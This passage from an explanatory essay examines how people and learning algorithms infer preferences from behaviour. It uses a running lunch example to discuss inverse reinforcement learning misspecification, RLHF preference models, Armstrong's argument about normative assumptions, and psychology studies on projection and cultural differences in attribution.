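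When it was unclear what the walker knew, both the program and human judges rated false beliefs and ordinary tastes as more likely explanations than temptation. Temptation explains those walks only if the values of the two meals fall within a narrow range, while a walker who doesn't know about the nearer shop would behave that way with many different tastes. This is a sensible restraint on judges who are too quick to infer weakness of will.

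The model still depends on a judgement about what counts as wanting something. It measures the walker's preference by undiscounted value, which makes impatience a distortion. A modeller who regarded impatience as a genuine wish to have pleasures soon could put the discount into the reward function and predict exactly the same walks. Evans and colleagues thus infer more about the person than they would with the Boltzmann rule, but they could not have learned from the walks which part of what they inferred to call the preference.

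### How errors in the model reach the answer

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error costs. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for judges with unlimited data. Suppose the person's true reward function is R\* and their real planner is g, while the judge assumes a planner f. The judge will settle on some reward function R′ that explains the behaviour under the wrong planner:

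f(R′) = g(R\*)

The mistake is harmless if R′ is equivalent to R\*. On a lenient standard, they are equivalent if the same policies are best under both. On a strict standard, they must rank every possible policy in the same order.

If a judge assumes perfect optimality, no departure from that model is safe, even on the lenient standard. On the strict standard, the Boltzmann rule tolerates only a wrong β. On the lenient one, it tolerates any planner under which the person gives every action some chance and takes the truly best actions more often than any others. A related planner, which gives the person a bonus for varying their actions, tolerates only a wrong weight on that bonus under the strict standard.

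The lenient condition determines whether Ben infers Ana's preference correctly. If Ana takes her preferred dessert most often, Ben will identify it correctly with the Boltzmann rule, even if her mistakes follow a complicated pattern. If temptation means she more often takes the dessert she likes less, he will identify the wrong one, and observing more lunches will make him more confident in the wrong answer.

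None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate either. Suppose cake gives Ana 1 more unit of pleasure now, while fruit gives her 5 units of well-being later, and she counts later things at a tenth of their value. Cake wins by 1 to 0.5. Ben sees how often she chooses cake but assumes she counts later things at nine tenths of their value. To explain the same choices, he has to conclude that the well-being is worth only about 0.56 to her, since 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5. If the same well-being were available immediately, Ben would still order her the cake, though she would value the well-being five times as much. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising because researchers usually set the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

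These standards are demanding, and the 2022 paper suggests that a slightly wrong discount rate would presumably give a nearly right answer. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a measure of how large the error can get, and concludes that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. This result concerns what can happen, not what usually does, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that a fitted β often helps with biased people. Ghosal and colleagues tested particular biases in small simulated worlds, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the model doesn't exclude.

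A bad model can also fit well, since the logarithm trick described earlier lets the Boltzmann rule fit almost any behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a convention, such as fixing the reward for doing nothing at zero, to select one of the reward functions that fit. If the person doesn't choose by the Boltzmann rule, the convention still selects a single reward function, but it may not be theirs.

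### Learning, imperfect and short-sighted subjects

Recent work relaxes the assumption that the subject already chooses competently. If Ana joined the company last week, some of her choices may be experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge who watches such a person but never sees the rewards she receives. It considers two kinds of learner, and what the judge can recover differs sharply between them.

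A "no-regret" learner is one whose average shortfall, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. For a single repeated choice, the judge can do well by assuming that whatever the learner took last is best. But no method can reliably recover how much she values each option, because once she has settled on cake, she may prefer it greatly or only slightly. The other kind of learner keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule while her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. Her continuing mistakes are useful because she makes those that lose little reward more often than those that lose a lot, so a judge who knows β can recover the values from how often she takes each option. In both cases the judge has to assume that she is learning what she really wants, since someone who is slowly acquiring a craving could look much the same.

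Other subjects never become good choosers. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine evidence from several imperfect people who share a goal. The judge declares a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result, and the method keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. Adding people can only shrink this set, and if they vary enough, the set can narrow to the right rewards even though nobody performed well. The resulting range reflects the remaining uncertainty better than a single answer would, provided that the declared limits don't exclude the true rewards.

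The idea applies to Ana if Ben treats Ana at the counter and Ana ordering ahead as two imperfect people who want the same things. If fruit is better by x, she loses 0.8x on average at the counter and 0.3x when ordering ahead. If cake is better by y, she loses 0.2y and 0.7y. Suppose Ben trusts the Ana who orders ahead more, and assumes that she loses at most 0.1 when ordering ahead and at most 0.5 at the counter. Then cake could be better by up to 0.14, or fruit by up to 0.33. If he swaps the two limits, cake could be better by up to 0.5, or fruit by up to 0.13. Ben no longer needs an exact model of how Ana decides, but the result still depends on his opinion of which Ana to trust.

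Foresight can vary within one person too. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that a person has one fixed reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. They fitted this model to data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. In episodes not used for fitting, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard model with unlimited foresight. The estimated foresight also correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsivity, which is some evidence that it measures something real.

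Yet the reward function it inferred was consistent with the one from the standard model. The gain came from a better account of how people plan. The reward functions may have agreed because the standard model was already right about what people want, or because both models share an assumption that the tasks couldn't test.

### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

Ben can also use what Ana approves of as evidence. One proposal is to assume that people's actions and approvals reflect the same wants but different biases. For example, an employer may favour applicants of one race when hiring but sincerely condemn this when asked. People also tend to discount the future less in what they endorse than in what they do. If wants and beliefs stay the same, any difference between what people do and what they approve of must come from bias, so a judge could find biases without listing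 them all beforehand.

This helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose Ana approves of cake on 30% of the occasions when Ben describes a lunch to her. The equations are then the same as for ordering ahead, with approval in place of the advance order. They give a difference of 2.23 but don't determine which channel it belongs to. Another channel, such as how she feels afterwards, adds one more equation but also one more unknown bias.

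The hiring example makes approval look like the better guide, but most readers already regard racial favouritism as a bias. Someone who grew up believing that dancing is sinful might dance happily every weekend and still disapprove of it when asked. Many people would treat the dancing as better evidence of what that person prefers. A machine could perhaps learn from examples to tell such cases apart, but somebody would have to label them.

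The comparison also misses any error that affects both channels. If Ana wrongly believes that the canteen's fruit is always unripe, she will avoid it and approve of avoiding it. So the proposal is most useful for finding where a judge needs to make a decision, and it may reduce how many assumptions the judge needs. The judge still has to make the decision, and the proposal can't show that one is needed where the channels agree.

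Approval also depends on what people believe about whoever will act on it. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that methods for learning preferences usually assume that people understand how a robot works, and can misjudge what people want when that assumption is wrong. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested a related idea with a simulated self-driving car. Participants compared pairs of videos, one of faster driving and one of more cautious driving, both legal. Some had first watched the car overtake safely, some had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some had watched neither.

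Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than those who had seen the safe overtaking (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Still, the effect is plausible, and it matters for interpretation because both groups may want a quick, safe ride and disagree only about whether this car can provide it. Similarly, Ana may tell Ben to get her cake because she doubts that he can pick a ripe pear. If he reads this as a report of her tastes, he will misjudge them even though she was frank.

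### Changing people to fit the model

So far the judge has adjusted the model to suit the person. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues try the reverse in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI systems, people compare pairs of behaviours and a program infers a reward function from their answers. The inference depends on an assumption about how people make these comparisons. The researchers asked whether they could get people to compare that way without changing what those people value.

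The participants compared short clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. It lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. One model, "partial return", assumes that people add up the points scored within each clip. Another, "regret", assumes that they judge how far each move fell short of the best one available. When one vehicle collects a coin while wandering off and the other heads straight for the destination, partial return can predict a preference for the first, while regret predicts a preference for the second.

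Showing people one model's totals beside each clip moved them towards that model, with about 40 people in each group. Training people to calculate one of the totals also worked, with ten people per group. When people trained in one game and compared clips in another, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out, though the control group was already closer to regret than to partial return.

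The lightest intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, only the question about immediate outcomes produced a significant shift. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction, and a question meant to encourage a third model instead moved people significantly towards the regret model.

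Whether this clarifies preferences or manufactures them depends on what stays fixed. In these experiments, the reward function stayed fixed because the researchers had taught every participant the scoring rules. "Which path do you prefer?" is vague, and someone who knows those rules could reasonably answer it in either way. A more precise question removes this ambiguity about the task. The researchers also knew the true scores, so they could check the results. In most of the experiments, the inferred reward functions led to nearly optimal driving more often than the control group's did.

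That check was necessary because the people trained to use partial return followed the model much more closely than the control group, yet the reward functions inferred from their answers performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the partial-return model, which can leave the underlying rewards undetermined. The fact that people follow a model closely is therefore not evidence that it can be used to infer what they value, since they can learn to give answers that leave out the needed information.

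Ana has not been taught a scoring rule for desserts. If Ben asks which dessert would be the better decision, she may say fruit, and if he asks which she would enjoy more at one o'clock, she may say cake. Both answers can be truthful, and Ben clarifies her preferences if he keeps both and records which question each one answered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest something similar for their own models. One can capture that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and the other can capture that buying the ticket was a poor decision. Ben manufactures a preference if he decides beforehand that wanting means making good decisions, trains Ana to answer in those terms, and then reports her consistent answers as a discovery about her. The risk is greater if the training also changes how she thinks about lunch, because Ben can then no longer check her answers against what she wanted before.

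## What agreement, endorsement and correct prediction show

People often seem to work out what others want, mostly without formal methods. Suppose Ben concludes that Ana prefers fruit but gives in to temptation at the counter. Carl, a colleague who has watched the same lunches, agrees, and when they tell Ana, she says they are exactly right. Ben then predicts that she will take cake on Thursday and order fruit for the following week, and she does both. He seems to have inferred her preferences from her behaviour after all.

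Armstrong answers this objection in *Is my result wrong?*, where he admits that he too found the theorem counter-intuitive at first. He accepts that Ben's method works, and tries to explain why it works and what Ben has to assume to use it.

### A shared way of interpreting people

In Armstrong's account, each person has an empathy module, E, which turns a record of someone's behaviour into an estimate of what they want. A prediction module, P, turns that estimate into a forecast of what they will do. Armstrong calls evolution "colossally lazy", and so expects both modules to vary little from one person to the next. Let h be the record of Ana's behaviour in ordinary circumstances. Ana also knows things that nobody else can observe, such as what went through her mind at the counter, and ȟ stands for this inner record. Then

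Ben's E(h) ≈ Carl's E(h) ≈ Ana's E(ȟ)

Ben and Carl agree because they apply nearly the same process to the same record. Ana agrees with them because she judges herself in nearly the same way. Ben's good forecasts are also unsurprising, because E and P evolved together.

Armstrong concludes from this that observers have approximate access to Ana's internal models, the comparisons she makes in her head. She has access to them when she applies E to herself, and the observers reach similar answers. But the three results would also match if E were wrong about everybody in the same way. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong therefore adds the explicit normative assumption that one human's model of another human's preferences and rationality is informative about that person's actual preferences and rationality.

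This assumption is modest, since it doesn't say how informative the model is. But "informative" has to mean that the model is right more often than not. Otherwise, the assumption would also allow a judge who always got preferences backwards, since their answers would be very informative to anyone who knew to reverse them.

Most people make this assumption without noticing. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you, Armstrong writes, they are probably angry with you. Somebody who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans, and a close friend who tells you a secret probably trusts you. Nearly everyone would accept these statements, including the people they describe. The one about drink is the most relevant to Ben because it concerns the planner rather than the wants. But folk wisdom also holds that drink brings out what people really want, and a judge who believed that would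 trust what Ana says when drunk over what she plans when sober.

Armstrong concludes that both sides are right, because nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assumptions, but people can do it with the assumptions that humans share. He even recommends that people trust their gut when judging others. He says some of his disputes come down to emphasis. He points out that a conclusion depends on an assumption, and the other person replies that the assumption is obviously true, though Armstrong was going to accept it anyway. This difference in emphasis hardly matters for ordering lunch, but it does matter if Ben offers Carl's agreement, Ana's laugh or Thursday's cake as proof that the assumption is true.

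### What Carl's agreement adds

Carl's agreement makes it less likely that Ben made a mistake that Carl didn't, such as miscounting the desserts or mishearing Ana's remark about fruit. If Carl sat at another table, kept his own count and reached the same verdict, Ben can worry less about both.

How much a second judge's agreement shows depends on how independent the two judges are. Suppose, for illustration, that each is right about cases like Ana's 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time (49/58). But if both apply the rule that regret is the sign of a mistake, they are always right or wrong together, and Carl's agreement leaves the chance that they are right at 70%.

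Adding more judges can make this worse. A hundred independent judges, each right 70% of the time, would split roughly 70 to 30, and the chance that all of them would be right is about 3 in 10 quadrillion. If all hundred say that Ana wants fruit, either the case is too easy to get wrong or they are all using the same rule. If they are using the same rule, the chance that it is right about Ana is still 70%.

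In *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments in many places, Klein and colleagues (2018) had 7,197 participants read a student's essay for or against the death penalty. Participants learned that the student had not chosen which side to argue, then estimated the student's real attitude on a scale from 1 to 15. The average estimate was 10.98 for the writer in favour and 4.45 for the writer against. Which side a student has to argue is no evidence of what the student thinks. How well the student argues might be, and participants did draw stronger conclusions from essays they found more persuasive, but that hardly justifies a gap of 6.5 points. Psychologists call this error correspondence bias, and because thousands of judges leaned the same way, their agreement was no evidence that they were right.

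### What Ana can confirm

Ana has information that Ben and Carl lack. She can tell them that she knows the fruit is ripe, that she doesn't take the cake home for a neighbour, and that she reached for it while promising herself it would be the last this week. If she is being honest, Ben and Carl can use her answers to rule out several explanations that they couldn't rule out from ten lunches.

Ana's inner record also shows how she reaches her decisions, which the policy π leaves out. As with Alice's poker hand, a truthful account of that process could give a judge reason to choose one planner over another, even when Ana's behaviour doesn't distinguish between them.

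However, the promise and the reaching are both facts about Ana, and she has to use her own E to decide which of them expresses her preference. If she and Ben share a rule about plans and impulses, her "yes" follows from that rule and doesn't test it.

Ana's answer may also depend on the order of Ben's questions. If he first asks whether she is trying to eat well, and only then which dessert she really wants, he may get a different answer than if he starts with the dessert. As evidence that people's assessments of their own values are unstable, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig, in which question order affected people's answers. They also cite a 2015 study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues on bias blind spots, people's partial inability to see their own biases. If Ben concludes that Ana has a bias that she can't see in herself, her denial is weak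 evidence that he is wrong.

Ben's verdict is also rather flattering. "You want fruit, but the cake gets the better of you" is kinder than "you like cake, and you talk about fruit to sound healthy". Ben could test how much her endorsement shows by having Carl give her the unkind version on another day. If she says that Carl has also described her exactly, her agreement can't help them choose between the two versions. If she rejects Carl's version and explains why, they have learned something, though they still have to judge whether her reason is a good one.

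### What Thursday's cake can test

Ana can prove a prediction wrong by choosing a pear, so predictions can eliminate some accounts of her preferences. On one account, she prefers cake by 1.39 everywhere and departs from that preference only through random error. This account predicts that she will choose cake 80% of the time when she orders ahead, as she does at the counter. If three of her ten advance orders are for cake, that record is about 340 times more probable if her true rate is 30% than if it is 80%, and Ben can drop the account.

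The four accounts in the earlier table survive, because they all fit both situations. More generally, if two pairs (p, R) and (p′, R′) produce the same policy, then

P(data | p, R) = P(data | p′, R′)

for any record of behaviour, so no successful prediction can favour one pair over the other.

The same limit applies to the modules. Ben's forecast is P(E(h)), so Thursday's lunch tests E and P only in combination. If E reversed every preference and P reversed them back before forecasting, Ben would predict the same lunches.

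A good reply to this is that Ben doesn't know Ana's whole policy, yet after watching a few dozen lunches he can make a decent guess about what she will do at a wedding buffet. The degenerate account, on which Ana wants whatever she does, predicts nothing about the buffet until she has been there. A reader of Armstrong's post made a related point, comparing values to the files on a computer. Someone who could simulate every transistor wouldn't need the idea of a file, but everyone else can use it to make useful predictions with little computation. The reader added that an argument like Armstrong's could equally prove that computers have no files.

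This is a strong reason to describe Ana in terms of wants and lapses, and successful predictions in new places support that description. But those predictions don't identify which wants and lapses she has. Perhaps she wants fruit but is tempted when she sees cake, or she wants cake but order forms make her feel that she ought to be good. Both accounts predict that she will choose cake at the buffet.

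### Judges who disagree

If everybody had the same E, nobody would notice having one. Armstrong accepts that it varies between people and cultures, and he and Mindermann collect evidence of this. In a study published in 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Hindus in India explained other people's behaviour. Of the explanations that pointed to either the person or the situation, the share that pointed to the person's personality or attitudes was higher among the Americans, according to a textbook summary, Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*. An American judge might attribute Ana's cake to a sweet tooth, while an Indian judge might mention that the canteen keeps the cake at the front. The second explanation leaves more room for the possibility that she would rather have fruit.

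The gap was wider among adults than among children, which suggests that people learn part of E as they grow up. Miller, too, attributed the differences to contrasting cultural ideas of what a person is, not to differences in cognitive ability or information. Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng later reported a similar pattern in *Culture and Cause*. American and Chinese students differed in how they saw the causes of social events but not of physical ones, so they don't seem to think differently about causes in general. English-language newspapers also explained crimes more by the criminal's character, and less by circumstances, than Chinese-language newspapers did for the same crimes.

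It is less clear how large such differences are. The essay experiment that Klein and colleagues repeated originally compared 58 American and 49 Japanese students. The Americans judged the two writers' real attitudes to be 7.5 points apart, and the Japanese judged them to be about 2.3 points apart. The replication's 6.5-point gap is an average over all its samples, so it confirms the error but not the contrast between cultures. *A Problem in Theory and More*, a re-analysis of the project's data, used simulations to show that a study with this design has very little power to detect cultural influences, so finding no difference would not be strong evidence that there is none.

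Subjects may differ as well as judges. In *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) asked students in northern California and Mumbai to rate five black gel pens and then choose one to keep. Of the 49 North Americans, 84% took the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62% of the 60 Indians. The Indians' ratings differed more from pen to pen, so their tastes were not vaguer. In a follow-up with 102 more Indian students, the researchers found no sign that people were avoiding the pen they thought most expensive. They attribute the difference to middle-class Indian life, which they say puts less weight on expressing preferences through choices and sometimes calls for holding them back.

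Suppose the students who passed over their favourite pen were split evenly among the other four. A Californian student is then 21 times as likely to take a particular pen if it is her favourite as if it is not (0.84 ÷ 0.04). In Mumbai the ratio is only about 6.5 (0.62 ÷ 0.095). A judge who learned to interpret choices in California would therefore be overconfident in Mumbai, much like a judge who sets β too high.

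Savani and colleagues limit their conclusions to everyday purchases by people like these students. Related research found that Indians and Americans differ in what they count as a choice. FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate this finding as successful and another as mixed. The pen study also assumes that a student's rating is her preference, but a student who leaves the nicest pen for somebody else may be doing what she wants.

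### Disagreement about what counts as a mistake

People who share a culture can also disagree about which choices are mistakes. The best-known case is a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In one common version, you choose between two options in a lottery with a hundred tickets. The safe option pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. The risky option pays $5 million on tickets 1 to 10 and nothing on ticket 11. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either option.

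If tickets 12 to 100 all pay $1 million, the safe option guarantees a million, and many people take it. If those tickets pay nothing, many of the same people switch to the risky option. Let u(x) be the value of x million dollars to someone who makes both choices. If such a person weighs each outcome by its probability, the tickets that pay the same either way cancel out, which leaves

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

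0.11 × u(1) < 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

No values satisfy both lines. The statistician Leonard Savage held that tickets 12 to 100 shouldn't affect the decision, because they pay the same either way. He had made the inconsistent choices himself when Allais presented the problem, but decided on reflection that they were a mistake. Allais considered them reasonable. A judge who agrees with Allais can accept both choices as those of someone who likes certainty. If the judge agrees with Savage instead, one of the choices must be treated as an error, and the judge has to work out which.

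In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people to make choices of this kind and then showed them arguments for the position they had rejected. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after reading the arguments, but many kept violating Savage's principle. The study had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical. A larger replication with real payments also found that violations persist.

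An influential experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) seemed to support Savage. They asked people whether they wanted to follow various rules of rational choice, let them make choices that might break those rules, and then pointed out any conflicts. People chose to follow the standard rules 85% of the time, compared with 10% for rules that said the opposite, and many revised their choices to fit the rules. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) re-analysed the results one rule at a time and found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. The first is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The second is that removing an option you wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change your choice. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the finding for this second rule. They found no such evidence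 for the independence rule, the one at issue in Allais's puzzle.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd opposite rules had made the standard ones look more attractive. They left out the opposite rules and displayed the lotteries so that people could easily see what they might regret. Endorsement ranged from about 40% to above 80%, depending on the rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person later changed the choices and then endorsed the rule, and as intentional if the person kept the choices and then rejected the rule. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional. The two experiments differed in several ways, so the absurd rules may not account for the whole difference in endorsement.

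Sticking to a choice doesn't prove that somebody has considered the rule it breaks and rejected it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that some rules are so complicated that people don't recognise a violation even when an experimenter prompts them. Similarly, if Ben points out that Ana's lunches conflict with her plans and she shrugs, she may have decided that the plans don't matter, or she may not have thought about it.

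### What disagreement brings to light

Another experiment that Klein and colleagues repeated was not about preferences, but it shows why disagreement is useful. Participants saw a blank map of a fictional city and marked where a rich or a poor person might live. Americans tended to put the rich person in the north and the poor person in the south, while people in Hong Kong did the opposite. According to the original researchers, wealth tends to be in the north of American cities and in the south of Hong Kong. The map contained no information about wealth, so both groups must have supplied it themselves. If all the participants had been American, their agreement might have looked like knowledge about the city.

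In the same way, Ben and Carl may not notice that they treat regret as a sign of a mistake until they meet someone who doesn't. Suppose their colleague Dina watches the same lunches, hears the same remark, and concludes that Ana likes cake and has learned to feel guilty about it. All three judges have the same record, so the record can't explain why Dina disagrees. Ben now has to say why he trusts Ana's regret, and can ask whether his reason is any good. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that any division of a person's behaviour into wants and mistakes also reflects the judge's culture, personality and past, and even the framing of the question.

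Disagreement doesn't show which judge is right, though, and it exposes only assumptions on which the judges differ. Everybody who put rich and poor people at opposite ends of the map assumed that the two groups live apart, and comparing Americans with people in Hong Kong would never have revealed this assumption. Ben, Carl and Dina may likewise all assume that Ana has one stable preference between cake and fruit.

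### Unusual situations

Armstrong expects E and P to work well only in typical situations, and to start failing if people can modify themselves at will or have to judge strange new beings, such as AI systems or mergers of humans and AI. His idea of "typical" is broad enough to include both Star Trek and seventh-century China, which are very typical compared with all the minds that could exist. He thinks Star Trek is the more typical of the two, because its aliens are mostly exaggerated modern humans, while the Chinese of that time had very different ideas about hierarchy and good behaviour.

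Armstrong gives the example of programmers who build a detector for clickbait, headlines that people click on but don't really want to read. They collect examples and adjust the program until its classifications look right to them. Both steps rely on the programmers' own E and P, even if the work feels like ordinary debugging. Armstrong doesn't object to this, since other people would mostly agree with their judgements. But he expects such a program to do badly in situations unfamiliar to its makers, and sometimes with people unlike them. He offers this as a prediction rather than an experimental result.

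Such a failure could happen with the rule about regret. Suppose Ana could choose between a pill that removes her craving for cake and a pill that removes her wish to eat well. Today, Ben can learn something from her regret after lunch, because she can't decide what she will regret. After either pill, she wouldn't regret her choice of dessert, so both pills would be acceptable under the rule, although they lead to opposite lunches. Ben and Carl could apply the rule to each pill and still agree perfectly.

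## Measuring how much of a judgement comes from the judge

Ben might misjudge Ana because he loves cake himself, or because they share a mistaken rule. The first is easier to test, because tastes vary and anyone can ask Ben about his. Psychologists and economists have run such tests with snacks, payments and medical treatments.

### The basic test

The test needs three records: what the judge prefers, what the judge thinks the subject prefers, and what the subject reports. Suppose many judges rate from 0 to 10 how much they like fruit and how much they think a colleague likes it, and the colleagues rate their own liking. The analyst then fits the equation

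verdict = a + b × (subject's report) + c × (judge's own preference) + error

The number c measures how much the judge's estimate changes for each point of difference in the judge's own rating, when the subject's report stays the same. Suppose two colleagues both report 8. A judge whose own rating is 9 estimates 8 for one of them, and a judge whose own rating is 3 estimates 5 for the other. The judges' own ratings differ by six points and their estimates differ by three, so c is 0.5.

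Researchers who study couples call this the Truth and Bias model. *Half Empty and Half Full?*, a study of how partners perceive each other's loving behaviour, uses the standard names, "tracking accuracy" for b and "assumed similarity", meaning projection, for c. If the analyst subtracts the subjects' average report from every rating, a is the "directional bias", the amount by which judges overestimate or underestimate people in general. Judges can have a directional bias without projecting. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020), 24 people in long-term couples made hypothetical medical decisions. They accepted risky life-saving treatment more readily for their partners than for themselves.

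The equation has to include both the subject's report and the judge's own preference because judges often resemble the people they judge. Suppose that b is 0.3 and c is 0.5, and that the tastes of judges and subjects correlate at 0.4 and have equal variance. Leaving out the judge's taste would raise the slope for the subject's report to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.5, making the judges seem much more insightful than they are. Leaving out the subject's report would raise the slope for the judge's taste to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.62, which exaggerates the projection. *Love Lost in Translation*, a study of how well people read their partners' positive emotions, includes assumed similarity so that its estimates of accuracy don't depend on the judge's own mood.

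Projection is often the larger of the two influences. Kenny and Acitelli (2001), in *Accuracy and bias in the perception of the partner*, applied the method to 238 dating and married couples. They found both accuracy and bias, but the bias was considerably stronger, especially when the questions were linked to the relationship. Similarly, in *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication*, people's judgements of their partner's feelings depended substantially more on their own feelings than on their partner's.

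To calculate c, an analyst needs many judges or many verdicts from the same judge. *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* gets repeated verdicts by dividing a couple's discussion into 30-second sections and using ratings for each one. But c measures how much Ben's own taste influences his verdicts about Ana, and that influence is not necessarily an error. If he knows little about her, his own taste is some evidence of hers, because people tend to like similar things, so even a perfect reasoner in his position would have a c above zero. An unreliable report can also inflate c. If Ana describes her tastes badly, but Ben knows them well and happens to share them, the equation will count some of his knowledge as projection.

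A more serious limit is that the test uses the subject's report as the right answer. If judges and subjects share a mistaken rule, such as the one about regret, the judges will still appear accurate. One of the studies described here calculates the right answer by a rule. The others use subjects' reports or choices as their standard, so they measure egocentric projection but not shared assumptions.

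### Learning a stranger's taste in snacks

Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, examined what happens to projection as evidence accumulates. They asked 31 people to fast for three hours, bid up to £3 for each of 40 snacks, and choose between the snacks in 20 pairs. The participants then had to learn which snack in each pair an earlier participant, their "partner", had chosen. They guessed 30 times for each pair, and after each guess a box marked one of the snacks as the answer. They knew the box was right 80% of the time and earned a penny for every correct guess.

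Participants made more errors on pairs where their partner's taste differed from their own. The difference was largest at the beginning, but their own tastes still affected their answers over the last ten showings of each pair, when they were no longer improving. They also answered faster when they chose the snack they themselves liked better.

An ideal learner would not keep making such errors. Each time the box marks a snack, the odds that this snack is the right answer rise by a factor of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). If a participant starts out 80% sure that her partner shares her taste, a single box marking the other snack brings her to even odds. Over 30 showings, the box will mark the right snack about 24 times and the wrong one about 6 times. Those 18 additional marks for the right snack multiply the odds in its favour by 4 to the power 18, or nearly 70 billion, which is enough to outweigh any reasonable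 first guess.

Tarantola and colleagues therefore looked for a second way in which people's own tastes could affect their answers. In their model, a participant builds up noisy evidence on each showing, like a particle drifting towards one of two finishing lines, and answers when the particle reaches a line. The feedback so far determines which way the particle tends to drift, and how fast. One place for the participant's own taste is the first guess, before any feedback:

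P(partner chose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × [v(A) − v(B)]))

Here v is the participant's own bid for a snack, and s sets how strongly she projects. The formula is the Boltzmann rule with the judge's values in place of the subject's. Her preferences can also affect the particle's starting point, which can lie closer to the line for the snack she prefers. Feedback soon outweighs the first guess, but the starting point is still as biased on the thirtieth showing as on the first.

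Of the four versions they first compared, the one with both influences best predicted people's answers and response times. So some of the projection was probably not a belief about the partner. A participant could learn that her partner chose the other snack and still lean towards her own favourite when answering. Ben might know that Ana wants fruit and still order her cake when he is in a hurry.

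Apparent projection may partly be a general tendency to favour whatever one likes, and a control experiment supports this reading. Another 30 people did the same task but were told only that they were learning a set of correct answers, which were in fact another person's choices. Their own tastes influenced their responses in much the same way, although they had no reason to assume that anybody was like them.

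The people who knew they were learning about a partner had an advantage only on the first showing of each pair, before any feedback, apparently because they also considered what most people like. For example, 90% of participants bid more for a Twix than for Polo Fruits, so someone who preferred the Polo Fruits could still guess that her partner had chosen the Twix.

### When projection makes judges more accurate

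Tarantola and colleagues then tested whether people would do better without these influences. They simulated each of the 61 participants from both experiments learning the tastes of each of the others, 1,000 times per pairing, and compared the results with those of a neutral learner equally prone to random errors. Simulated learners with influences as strong as those in the experiment gave 0.69 percentage points more correct answers than the neutral learner.

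The gain from projection is small, and it exists because participants' tastes predicted one another's. The best setting for the first guess alone added 7.2 points on the first showing and almost nothing after learning had levelled off. The best setting for the starting point alone added only 1.2 points on the first showing, but about 0.2 points remained to the end. Everybody makes occasional slips, and a slip towards one's own favourite is more likely to be right than a random one. Projection helped more when the feedback was worse, adding 1.8 points when the feedback was right only 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced people's real preferences with random ones, learners that projected were less accurate than the neutral learner.

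Even when projection raises average accuracy, it can make judges less accurate about people with unusual tastes. On a typical pair, about 70% of participants preferred the same snack. If judges had no other information and always guessed their own favourite, they would be right about 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50% for random guessing. But they would be right about 70% of the time for subjects with the common preference and only 30% of the time for those with the rarer one. If Ana's tastes are unusual, a random guess would be more accurate than that of a colleague who projects. A judge who always guessed the more popular snack would be right about 70% of the time overall, but always wrong about people who prefer the other snack.

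### When the subject changes the judge

Projection becomes an error when judges give their own tastes too much weight. The false consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinions, traits and preferences. Devaine and Daunizeau (2017), in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, argue that something like it follows from good reasoning. Nobody knows exactly how patient or cautious to be, but everyone has learned something about it from experience. A person's own attitude reflects that experience, so it is a sensible first guess at anyone else's.

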